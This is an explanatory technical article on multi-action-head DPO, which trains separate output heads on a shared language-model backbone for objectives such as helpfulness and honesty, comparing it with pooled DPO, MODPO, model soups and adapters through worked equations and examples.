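# Multi-action-head architectures for aligning language models to several objectives at once

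## What it means to align one model to several objectives

Aligning a language model means training it to give answers closer to what people want, and people usually want more than one thing. A mathematics tutor should get the result right and also keep the student interested, and an assistant that answers questions should be useful without making things up. Researchers call each of these qualities an objective, and they call training one model toward several of them multi-objective alignment. In an ordinary language model, all the objectives act through a single output layer, so an update that makes answers more helpful can also make them less honest. One family of designs addresses this by giving each objective its own small set of parameters, attached to a shared network.

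### How a model chooses its next token

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) divides the computation into two parts. A large neural network, the backbone, takes in the prompt and all the text so far and turns them into a hidden state, a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers. The second part, the output head, is a single matrix $W$ with one column of $d$ numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives one score per token, and these scores are the logits:

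$$z = W^\top h$$

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program can then take the top-scoring token every time or draw one at random. In the second case, as *FlashHead* (2026) sets out, it first divides the logits by a "temperature", and a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. The chosen token joins the text and the whole computation runs again. The probability of a complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

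$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The backbone passes only the hidden state to the head, so the head is easy to replace. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that one backbone can serve quite different purposes if engineers swap the head.

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes text generation in reinforcement learning terms, as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, the action is the next token, and the language model is the policy, the rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Each action appends a token to the state, and the reward arrives only when the response is complete. The output head is called an action head because it is the layer that turns a state into probabilities over actions. A model with several action heads has several of these layers, each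 of which computes its own next-token distribution from the same hidden state.

### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

It is often easier to get people to say which of two answers is better than to have experts write good ones. Much alignment training therefore uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, and a judge, who may be a person or another model, has marked $y^w$ as the better response and $y^l$ as the worse.

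The older way to use such pairs begins with a reward model, which is a language model with an added linear layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a whole response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual training, which is based on the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, the probability that a judge prefers one response to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The reward model minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l))$, so it learns to score preferred responses above rejected ones. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses with high rewards, minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two models, which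 measures how far apart their probability distributions are. It matters because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model. The penalized problem has an exact solution: the best policy is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward,

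$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\propto$ means "proportional to". To get actual probabilities one would have to divide the right-hand side by $Z(x)$, its sum over all possible responses, which is far too large to compute. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only that difference. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

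$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^w,y^l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta = \log\rho(y^w) - \log\rho(y^l)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the preference pairs, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the probability $\pi_\theta$ gives to response $y$ divided by the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives to it. $\Delta$ measures how far training has moved the model toward the winner and away from the loser, compared with the reference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the constraint on drift still applies, but implicitly, through the reference model in the two ratios.

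The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the model must move from the reference to lower the loss by a given amount. At the start of training the two models are identical, so $\Delta$ is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, so that $\Delta$ becomes $\log 4$, about 1.39. The loss then falls to 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$ and to 0.41 with $\beta = 0.5$. Each gradient step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, and the step is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

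### When helpfulness and honesty disagree

The DPO loss takes into account which of two responses is better, but not the standard used to judge them. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a separate set of pairs for each standard from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates responses on several qualities. For each quality, they paired the highest-rated response with the lowest-rated one and left out ties. This produced 59,200 pairs for helpfulness and 57,300 for honesty. The same response can be preferred in a helpfulness pair and rejected in an honesty pair.

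In one of Shen and colleagues' test prompts, the model must use a passage to answer what the president of Real Madrid thinks about Ronaldo's contract. An answer that reports the passage correctly is both more helpful and more honest than one that garbles it, but the two objectives can conflict when both answers are competent. The output trained for helpfulness interpreted the passage and speculated about the player's future, while the output trained for honesty kept to what the passage states. A reader who wants insight may prefer the speculative answer, even though the other is more honest.

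Other prompts show no such tension. When a prompt asked how to scan files for credit card numbers, the helpfulness-trained output included a usable script, but the installation command was faulty and the script printed the card numbers it found on the screen. The honesty-trained output avoided both faults, which also made it more useful in those respects. Across the evaluation set, helpfulness and honesty scores had a correlation of 0.715, but the two objectives disagreed on 24.2% of the samples. Whether they conflict depends on the prompt, so a method that assumes they always or never conflict will be wrong on a sizable part of the data.

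When objectives can conflict, "the best model" needs a more careful definition. Suppose model A scores 0.60 on helpfulness and 0.30 on honesty, model B scores 0.55 and 0.40, and model C scores 0.54 and 0.35. B beats C on both objectives, so there is no reason to keep C. The choice between A and B depends on what the user values. A and B form the Pareto front, the set of models for which no alternative improves one objective without worsening another. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rewarded soups* that nobody knows the true front of a real system, because better data or a better algorithm might always push it outward. Researchers can only compare the fronts that different methods reach under the same conditions.

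### Three methods with one output head

The simplest method pools the pairs from all objectives into one dataset and runs ordinary DPO on it, which Shen and colleagues call single-head DPO. It takes one training run and no reward model, and it raises few problems on pairs where the objectives agree. Where they disagree, the labels cancel. If the two Ronaldo answers appear twice, once with the speculative answer as the winner and once with the cautious one, the two losses are $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ and $-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. Their sum is smallest at $\Delta = 0$, where training began. If three labels in four favor the same answer, the optimum moves to $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = 3/4$, so the model leans toward the majority. In both cases, training loses the information that each label was right by its own objective's standard.

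In a full network, the result can be worse than no progress, because updates for one prompt also change the answers to others. When Shen and colleagues trained a single-head model with DPO on pairs selected for conflict between the objectives, it ended up worse than the starting model on both.

A more principled method does the combining inside the loss. Combining several objectives into one number before the update is called scalarization, and the version for DPO is MODPO, short for multi-objective direct preference optimization, which comes from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*. The developer fixes a training weight $\alpha_i$ for each objective, with the weights summing to 1, and the goal is the policy that maximizes the weighted sum of rewards under the usual penalty for drift. Training uses the preference pairs of only one objective, $k$.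 The others enter through reward models, which the developer has to train beforehand or obtain elsewhere:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\alpha_k}\,\Delta - \frac{1}{\alpha_k}\sum_{i\neq k}\alpha_i\big(r_i(x,y^w) - r_i(x,y^l)\big)\right)\right]$$

The second term is the margin. Suppose the pairs are labeled for honesty, a reward model scores helpfulness, and both weights are one half. The expression inside $\sigma$ is then $2\beta\Delta$ minus the helpfulness gap between winner and loser. If the honest winner is also more helpful by one point, the loss starts at 1.31 and training pushes strongly toward that answer. If the winner is less helpful by one point, as the cautious Ronaldo answer might be, the loss starts at 0.31 and the push is weak. The margin thus adjusts how strongly each honesty label affects training, whereas pooling would add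 a second label that could conflict with it.

Zhou and colleagues prove that this loss has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on the weighted reward. Training with it also takes less compute than reinforcement learning, at 4.0 GPU hours per model against 13.8 in their safety experiments. In a test with simulated judges, MODPO also did better than pooled DPO with weighted losses. They suggest that MODPO gains from learning one objective at a time, whereas pooling mixes two noisy sets of labels.

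This method fixes the balance between objectives before training, so a user who wants a little more honesty needs another model. Zhou and colleagues trained six models, one per weighting, to trace a single front between helpfulness and harmlessness. The number of possible weightings grows quickly with the number of objectives. If weights move in steps of one tenth, two objectives allow 11 weightings, three allow 66 and four allow 286. The method also assumes that preferences add up linearly, which Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation. All the objectives still act on one head, so each model's token probabilities reflect one compromise among them.

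Merging takes the opposite route and keeps the objectives apart until training is over. The developer trains one full model per objective, all from the same starting point, and then averages their parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The result is called a soup. Because the mixing weights $w_i$ are chosen after training, the same set of trained models covers every balance of the objectives, and adding an objective requires only one new training run. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses three dimensions of style, each with two opposite preferences, so six models cover eight possible combinations. With ten such dimensions, 20 models would cover 1,024 combinations.

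It is not obvious why averaging the weights of nonlinear networks should work. Rame and colleagues say it requires linear mode connectivity, which means that the merged model must score at least as high on every objective as the weighted average of the original models' scores. They find that this condition holds when the models all start from one pretrained model and stay close to it, but fails for networks trained from scratch. In their summarization tests, merging two models produced nearly the same front of trade-offs as a series of separate runs on weighted rewards, slightly worse on one dataset and slightly better on the other.

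Jang and colleagues' comparison is less clear. When GPT-4 was the judge, soups had the highest average win rate, at 55.2%, compared with 52.5% for a single model given the preferences in its prompt. When humans judged, the prompted model scored higher, at 58.7% compared with 55.3% for soups.

The models merged into a soup are trained separately, so none of them learns from the other objectives' data. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) observed that, as a result, specialists scored highest on their own reward but poorly on the other, and merging them gave a worse trade-off than training a single model on both. Another drawback they note is that a service whose users all want different balances must merge parameters again for each request.

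### Where the separate parameters can sit

Pooling and MODPO share every parameter among the objectives, and a soup of full models shares none during training. A model can also fall between these extremes, sharing most of its parameters and reserving a few for each objective. The main choice is then where in the network to put the reserved parameters.

One option is to give each objective its own output matrix $W_i$ on a shared backbone, as in Multi-Action-Head DPO (MAH-DPO), the method of Shen and colleagues. One pass through the backbone produces a hidden state that every head can use, so an additional objective adds little computation. But the heads can differ only in how they convert that state into token scores. The objectives still share the backbone and can interfere with each other there.

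The separate part can also sit inside the layers, usually as a LoRA adapter. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a trainable correction, so that the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$. The inner dimension of $B$ and $A$, called the rank, can be as low as one or two even where $W_0$ has more than 12,000 rows. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the stored file for one adaptation shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An adapter changes the hidden state, so an objective can alter the model's behavior more than it could through a head alone. But two objectives with different adapters no longer share a hidden state, so computing both sets of logits takes two passes through the network.

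The last place is the input. A learned prefix is a short run of trainable vectors placed before the user's text, and swapping it changes the model's behavior while the network's own parameters stay the same. Gupta and colleagues instead write the desired weight of each objective into the prompt as ordinary text and train the whole model to follow it. Hu and colleagues found that prefixes were hard to optimize and that performance did not rise steadily with the number of trainable parameters. A prefix also uses up part of the text length that the model can handle.

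## Several output heads on one shared network

Multi-Action-Head DPO (MAH-DPO) separates the objectives only after the backbone has finished its computation. Yiran Shen, Yu Xia and Prithviraj Ammanabrolu of the University of California, San Diego, developed the method with Jonathan Chang of Databricks. They released it as a preprint in October 2025 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

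MAH-DPO is the training part of a larger framework that Shen and colleagues call MAHALO. The framework also includes process reward models, which score partial answers step by step. Before training, these models label some of the preference pairs. When the trained model generates text, the program samples five candidates for the next step of the answer and keeps the one the reward models score highest. MAH-DPO also works without reward models, since its helpfulness and honesty pairs come directly from the ratings in UltraFeedback and the trained heads can generate text without guidance.

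### One hidden state, several distributions

A model for $H$ objectives has one backbone and $H$ output matrices, $W_1$ to $W_H$. Each matrix has the same shape as the head of an ordinary language model. The backbone processes the prompt and the text so far once, and each head multiplies the resulting hidden state by its own matrix:

$$z_i = W_i^\top h, \qquad \pi_i(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(z_i)_v$$

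A model with $H$ heads produces $H$ sets of logits, and so $H$ probability distributions, for the same next token. Shen and colleagues used two heads each for mathematics and tutoring (accuracy and engagement) and three for human values (helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness). They also trained one model with five heads for the mathematics and human-values objectives together.

Two heads can produce different token probabilities from the same hidden state because each multiplies it by a different matrix. For example, let the backbone output $h = (2, 1)$, and let the vocabulary consist of "will", "may" and "not". One head has the columns $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$, so its logits are 2, 1 and 0, and it gives "will" a probability of 0.67 and "may" 0.24. Another head has the columns $(0.5, 0)$, $(0.5, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$, so its logits are 1, 2 and 0, and it gives "will" 0.24 and "may" 0.67.

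To generate each token, the program uses the logits of one head or mixes those of several. It adds the token to the text, and the backbone computes the next hidden state from the longer text. The heads can therefore share a backbone pass only while their text is the same. A user who wants a complete answer from each head has to run generation once per head, because the hidden states differ as soon as the answers do.

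### Starting the heads and fixing the reference

Shen and colleagues first put the model through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce example responses. Each head then starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model's head, plus a small amount of random noise, so every head works as a language model from the first step. A head with random weights would produce gibberish and have to learn the whole vocabulary from preference pairs.

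The noise is meant to encourage the heads to specialize, and its scale is 0.001 for mathematics and tutoring and 0.005 for human values. If the scale is the standard deviation of each entry, and the numbers in $h$ are around 1 in size, the smaller setting shifts a logit by about 0.06, which changes a token's odds by about 6%. Each head receives updates only from its own objective's pairs, so even without noise, two identical heads would differ after one training step and would probably grow apart.

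MAH-DPO trains the backbone as well as the heads, so its reference model needs more care than in a design that trains only the heads. DPO limits drift through the ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the reference's. If the reference used the same changing backbone with the original head, the ratio would stay close to 1 as long as $W_i$ stayed close to that head, however far the backbone had moved, and nothing would restrain the backbone. Shen and colleagues therefore give the reference its own frozen copy of the backbone and the fine-tuned head without noise. The reference shares no parameters with the model in training, so the ratio captures changes in both the backbone and the head.

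All the heads share one reference model because they all started from the same model. Training requires keeping this second full network in memory, unless the developer computes and stores the reference probabilities beforehand. The finished model does not need the reference.

### What another head costs

The size of a head is the length of the hidden state times the size of the vocabulary. The published configuration file for Qwen2.5-7B, on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, gives 3,584 for the first and 152,064 for the second. The instruction-tuned variant that Shen and colleagues trained has the same dimensions in its configuration, also on Hugging Face. One head therefore has

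$$3{,}584 \times 152{,}064 = 544{,}997{,}376$$

parameters, or 1.09 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each. The parameter count given by Qwen, the model's developer, is consistent with this. The model has 7.61 billion parameters in total and 6.53 billion without embeddings, and the difference is about two matrices of 545 million. One of them is the output head, and the other is the input embedding, the table that turns each token into a vector.

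In some models, a single matrix serves as both the input embedding and the output head. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that developers often tie the two, but the Qwen2.5-7B configuration keeps them separate. In a tied model, training the head would also change how the network represents its input. A developer would have to separate the embedding from the head before adding objective-specific heads, so even the first one would make the model larger.

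Shen and colleagues measured memory use on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that a second head raised it from 14.57 to 15.61 GB. This increase of 1.04 GB is slightly below the calculated 1.09 GB, probably because the measurement uses units of $2^{30}$ bytes, which software often also labels "GB". The single-head model's weights take 15.23 billion bytes, which would not fit in 14.57 GB if a gigabyte meant a billion bytes. In units of $2^{30}$ bytes, the weights take 14.19 and one head takes 1.015, which is close to the measured increase.

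Other ways of giving Qwen2.5-7B a separate part for one objective differ greatly in size:

| Separate part | Parameters | Storage at 16 bits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low-rank correction to the head, rank 16 | 2.5 million | 5 MB |
| LoRA adapter in every layer, rank 16 | 40.4 million | 81 MB |
| Full output head | 545 million | 1.09 GB |
| Full second model | 7.62 billion | 15.23 GB |

The figure for LoRA comes from a published adapter for the instruction-tuned model, FriendliAI's *AffectGPT Qwen2.5 7B LoRA epoch60*, which covers seven weight matrices in each of the 28 layers. A full head has 13.5 times as many parameters, so an adapter of the same design would need a rank of about 216 to match it. In the conference's plain-language summary, Shen and colleagues describe the heads as "small goal-specific decision layers". They are small compared with the whole network, but each is much larger than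 this adapter.

Heads still take much less storage than separate models. About 14 heads take up as much space as one copy of the network. Qwen2.5-7B with five heads takes 19.6 GB, whereas five full models would take 76 GB. Training takes more memory. A common mixed-precision setup with the Adam optimizer needs about 16 bytes per trainable parameter for the weight, gradient and running averages, or 8.7 GB per head on top of about 113 GB for the backbone and input embedding.

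The entry in the table that needs the least storage replaces $W_i$ with the original head plus a low-rank correction, $W_0 + \Delta W_i$. Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained such corrections in *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, although for a purpose unrelated to preferences. Storing heads of this kind for ten or twenty objectives would take little space, but each could change even less than a full head could.

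### What a head can and cannot change

For any single hidden state other than zero, some head exists that produces any desired set of logits, because every token has its own column. The restriction is that one matrix has to serve every context. The difference between the scores of two tokens $u$ and $v$ is always a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$:

$$z_u - z_v = (w_u - w_v)^\top h$$

where $w_u$ and $w_v$ are the two tokens' columns. A head can change the weights in this sum. It cannot combine the numbers in any other way, and if two contexts lead to the same $h$, every head treats them identically.

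Suppose one number in $h$, called $a$, is $+1$ when a passage supports a claim and $-1$ when it contradicts it. Another number, $b$, is $+1$ when the user asks whether the claim is true and $-1$ when the user asks whether it is false. The right answer is "yes" when $a$ and $b$ have the same sign and "no" otherwise. A head that answers "yes" when $c_1a + c_2b + d$ is positive and "no" when it is negative cannot get all four cases right. The scores for the two "yes" cases add up to $2d$, and so do the scores for the two "no" cases, so $d$ would have to be both positive and negative. But if an earlier layer computes the product $ab$ and stores it in $h$, a head can answer correctly from that number alone. Information that a weighted sum can extract is called linearly readable.

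Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of alignment is linearly readable in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They froze the backbone of an unaligned base model and trained only a correction to its output head. They trained this correction to match the next-token distribution of the same model's aligned version as closely as a change to the head alone allows.

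On safety, the new head was enough. Llama 2 7B gave maximally harmful answers to 66% of harmful requests before alignment, and both the aligned model and the base model with a new head gave none. Toxicity scores also fell to zero with the head alone. Mathematics and truthfulness improved less evenly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics problems, and the percentage of answers on a factual test that were both true and informative:

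| Model | Math: base | Math: new head | Math: aligned | Truthful: base | Truthful: new head | Truthful: aligned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 | 34 | 66 | 68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 | 23 | 55 | 71 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.4 | 27.7 | 44.0 | 33 | 64 | 75 |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8 | 67.0 | 72.3 | 40 | 65 | 74 |

In mathematics, the head recovered between a quarter and three fifths of the gain from alignment. The truthfulness test had only 100 questions, so the two-point gap for Llama 2 7B means little, but the gaps of 9 to 16 points for the other models are all in the same direction. The heads had an advantage because Chen and colleagues trained them on questions from the same four datasets as the test questions. A head trained on less similar data might do worse.

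One of the mathematics problems shows where a head falls short. A customer buys three dozen donuts at \$68 per dozen, two dozen cupcakes at \$80 and six dozen cheesecakes at \$55. The base model added the three per-dozen prices and answered \$203. With the new head, it wrote out the steps and found the correct subtotals of \$204, \$160 and \$330, but gave their sum as \$894. The aligned model reached the right total, \$694. When Chen and colleagues gave the base model the aligned model's working up to that point, it still ranked 8 above the 6 that the aligned model wrote. Getting that digit right depends on combining several numbers from earlier in the text, and the frozen backbone had not done so in a form the head could use.

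Mathematics performance improved even though the backbone stayed the same, because a head's choices affect later hidden states. Fuadi and colleagues point out that a correction to the head leaves the earlier computation for the current token unchanged, but a different token can change the computation that follows. In the bakery problem, the new head began the answer with "To find" where the base model would have started a heading. The backbone then continued a worked solution, using abilities it already had. Chen and colleagues found that the base and aligned models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens of a response. They also found that the new head almost eliminated the difference in those tokens but left more of it later in the response.

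A head can bring out a way of reasoning that the backbone already supports by choosing words that lead into it, but teaching the network a better way of reasoning requires changes to earlier layers. *DiaBlo* (2025), which introduces a method for fine-tuning only selected blocks of each weight matrix, compares training different layers of Llama3-8B. The model reached 60.67% on school mathematics problems when only the first eight of its 32 layers were trainable, and 31.63% when only the last eight were. The experiment did not include the output head, which comes after all of these layers. The choice of weight matrices to train also matters. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that adapters confined to the attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text, did worse than adapters on all weight matrices, even with the same number of parameters.

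Fuadi and colleagues ran the same models on NVIDIA and AMD chips, which round slightly differently, and trained a low-rank correction to the head to make the AMD logits match the NVIDIA ones. The correction fit its training responses but increased the error on new ones in both models they tried. The mismatch behaved like random noise, so a head could not predict it from the hidden state.

MAH-DPO avoids part of this limitation because it trains the backbone together with the heads. Training can add information to $h$ that one head uses and another ignores by giving it zero weight. The hidden state has 3,584 numbers, which may leave plenty of room for this. But the computation that produces $h$ is still the same for every head. If accuracy and engagement required different ways of working through a problem, the backbone would have to carry out both at every token or only one of them, and switching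 heads at that token would not change that computation.

The same limitation matters when a developer wants to add an objective to a finished model. Training a new head on the frozen backbone leaves the existing heads untouched, but it recreates the conditions of Chen and colleagues' experiment. A new head alone may be enough for safety or tone but too little for an objective that depends on better reasoning. Continuing to train the backbone removes this limitation but changes the hidden states that the existing heads use, so the developer would have to test those heads again and perhaps retrain them.

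## How the heads are trained together

Each training step in MAH-DPO updates a head and the shared backbone. The head update affects one objective, while the backbone update alters the hidden state that every head uses. Shen and colleagues argue that this arrangement limits interference because conflicting labels never train the same output layer. The gradients of a single step show that its success depends on what happens in the backbone.

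### One training step

The developer prepares a separate dataset of preference pairs for each objective, $\mathcal{D}_1$ to $\mathcal{D}_H$. At each step the program draws a batch of pairs, groups them by source dataset into $\mathcal{B}_1$ to $\mathcal{B}_H$, and routes each group to the head for that objective. A pair from the honesty dataset therefore goes to the honesty head, whatever its text is about.

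For each pair, the backbone processes the prompt with the winning response and the prompt with the losing one. Head $i$ turns the hidden states into token probabilities, and the program adds up their logarithms over the response to get $\log \pi_i(y \mid x)$. The frozen reference model supplies the same quantities for comparison. The loss for the pair is the ordinary DPO loss, computed with the probabilities of head $i$:

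$$\ell_i = -\log\sigma(\beta\,\Delta_i), \qquad \Delta_i = \log\rho_i(y^w) - \log\rho_i(y^l)$$

Here $\rho_i(y)$ is the probability that head $i$ gives to response $y$, divided by the reference model's probability. The program averages these losses within each group, which gives $\bar{\ell}_i$, and adds the averages, using the training weights $\alpha_i$, which sum to 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAH-DPO}} = \sum_{i=1}^{H} \alpha_i\,\bar{\ell}_i$$

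Extra heads add little computation to a training step. The loss for an honesty pair uses only the honesty head's logits, so the program can skip the other heads. Training time therefore depends mainly on the number and length of the pairs.

Averaging within groups matters when the datasets differ in size. For mathematics, Shen and colleagues had 5,574 accuracy pairs and 7,930 engagement pairs. A random batch of 128 would contain about 53 accuracy pairs and 75 engagement pairs, so a plain average over the batch would give engagement 59% of the weight. With group averages and equal $\alpha_i$, each objective gets half the weight, so one accuracy pair counts about 1.4 times as much as one engagement pair.

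To make training more stable, they suggest drawing a similar number of pairs from each objective, or adjusting $\alpha_i$ when the datasets differ in size. Their batch sizes, 128 for two heads and 120 for three, divide evenly, which would suit the first option. But with 64 pairs from each objective in a batch, the accuracy data would run out after 87 batches and the engagement data after 124, so the program would have to repeat accuracy pairs or leave some engagement pairs unused.

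### Where the gradients go

The gradient of the loss gives the change in each parameter that would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. To find it, start with a single token $v$. Let $p$ be the vector of probabilities that head $i$ gives to the whole vocabulary, and let $e_v$ be a vector with a 1 in the place of $v$ and zeros elsewhere. The derivative of $\log \pi_i(v)$ with respect to the logits is $e_v - p$. Since $z_i = W_i^\top h$, it follows that

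$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_i(v)}{\partial W_i} = h\,(e_v - p)^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial \log \pi_i(v)}{\partial h} = W_i\,(e_v - p)$$

The first expression is a matrix of the same shape as the head, and each of its columns is a multiple of $h$. The second is a vector of the same dimension as $h$. It gives the direction to move the hidden state to make $v$ more likely under this head.

For a whole pair, these terms add up over the tokens of the winner and count negatively over the tokens of the loser. The DPO loss multiplies the result by a factor $c_i$:

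$$\nabla_{W_i}\ell_i = -c_i\left[\sum_{t \in y^w} h_t\,(e_{y_t}-p_t)^\top - \sum_{t \in y^l} h_t\,(e_{y_t}-p_t)^\top\right], \qquad c_i = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta_i)$$

The loss $\ell_i$ does not contain the matrix of any other head, so its gradient with respect to $W_j$ is zero whenever $j \neq i$. The backbone parameters $\theta_b$ appear in every loss. For the full batch this gives

$$\nabla_{W_j}\mathcal{L} = \alpha_j\,\nabla_{W_j}\bar{\ell}_j, \qquad \nabla_{\theta_b}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{H}\alpha_i\,\nabla_{\theta_b}\bar{\ell}_i$$

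Head $j$ receives the gradient of its own objective only, and the backbone receives the weighted sum of all of them.

Shen and colleagues derive the same result and conclude that conflicts over tokens never cancel directly within one head, which follows from the algebra. They also conclude that averaging in the backbone is less harmful than averaging in the head, because training the backbone can strengthen structure the objectives share or produce features that help the heads differ. This is possible under the formula but not guaranteed.

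A weighted sum can also favor one objective at the expense of another. Suppose the backbone had just two parameters, and gradient descent would change them by $(4, 0)$ to reduce the helpfulness loss and by $(-1, 1)$ to reduce the honesty loss. With equal weights, the update is the average, $(1.5, 0.5)$. This points partly against $(-1, 1)$, so a small step along it increases the honesty loss. A small step along $(1, 2)$ would reduce both losses. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), who propose RACO, a method for conflicting objectives, make this criticism of weighted losses in general, and it applies to the MAH-DPO backbone as much as to a single-head model.

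The factor $c_i$ offsets some of this imbalance. With $\beta = 0.1$, $c_i$ is 0.05 at the start of training, when $\Delta_i = 0$, and falls to 0.012 once $\Delta_i$ reaches 20. An objective that the model has largely learned therefore contributes less to the backbone update, and one that lags behind makes up a larger share of it.

The closest single-head comparison to MAH-DPO is DPO loss weighting, which Zhou and colleagues tested as a simpler baseline for MODPO. It adds the DPO losses from two datasets with fixed weights, which is the same as MAH-DPO with all the pairs sent to one head. MODPO trains on the pairs of only one objective, although Shen and colleagues describe it as combining the DPO gradients of several objectives in one output layer. MODPO's optimum is also a single compromise distribution.

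If the heads start out identical, the first backbone update in MAH-DPO is the same as the one DPO loss weighting would make on the same batch. The two methods update the backbone differently only once the heads differ.

### A conflict worked through by hand

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, each one token long. The helpfulness pair marks A as better, the honesty pair marks B as better, and both training weights are one half. To keep the arithmetic short, the heads start without noise, the hidden state $h$ goes to them without a final normalization layer, and training uses plain gradient descent on the heads and on $h$ itself.

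Let $u_i$ be the column for A minus the column for B in head $i$, so that $u_i^\top h$ is the lead of A over B in logits. Both answers start from the same hidden state, so the $p$ terms cancel and the gradients are simple. Head 1 is for helpfulness and head 2 for honesty:

| Parameter | Gradient from the helpfulness pair | Gradient from the honesty pair |
|---|---:|---:|
| Column for A, in the pair's own head | $-\tfrac{1}{2}c_1 h$ | $+\tfrac{1}{2}c_2 h$ |
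| Column for B, in the pair's own head | $+\tfrac{1}{2}c_1 h$ | $-\tfrac{1}{2}c_2 h$ |
| Hidden state, shared | $-\tfrac{1}{2}c_1 u_1$ | $+\tfrac{1}{2}c_2 u_2$ |

At the start, $c_1 = c_2$ and $u_1 = u_2$. In a model with one head, both pairs act on the same two columns, and their gradients cancel. The gradients on the hidden state also cancel, whether the model has one head or two, so only separate heads can change.

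Let $h = (2, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$, with a learning rate of 0.4. Both heads start with the column $(0.5, 0)$ for A and $(0, 1)$ for B, so both answers have a logit of 1 and a probability of one half. In the helpfulness head, the first step adds $(0.2, 0.1)$ to the column for A and subtracts it from the column for B. In the honesty head, the same step subtracts $(0.2, 0.1)$ from the column for A and adds it to the column for B.

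| After one step | Single head | Helpfulness head | Honesty head |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logits of A and B | 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Probability of A | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Loss on each pair it trains on | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

On the second step, the gradient on the hidden state is no longer zero. The heads now have $u_1 = (0.9, -0.8)$ and $u_2 = (0.1, -1.2)$, and both factors $c_i$ are 0.27. The combined gradient is $-\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.27 \times (u_1 - u_2)$, or about $(-0.11, -0.05)$, so gradient descent moves $h$ to about $(2.04, 1.02)$. With the heads held fixed, this increases the lead of A in the helpfulness head and the lead of B in the honesty head by about 2% each. In general, the backbone moves $h$ along $u_1 - u_2$, the direction in which the heads differ, which strengthens the feature that separates them. This is the mechanism Shen and colleagues mean when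 they say the backbone can learn features that support distinct heads.

The conflict in the backbone has only partly gone away. The helpfulness pair pushes $h$ along $u_1$, and the honesty pair pushes it along $-u_2$. The cosine between these directions, which is $-1$ for exact opposites, has risen only to $-0.72$, so much of each push still cancels.

If the second step contains only the helpfulness pair, $h$ moves along $u_1$, and A's lead rises in both heads. The rise in the honesty head is 72% as large as in the helpfulness head, even though the honesty label favors B. Separate heads do not prevent this interference, and later updates from the honesty head have to undo it.

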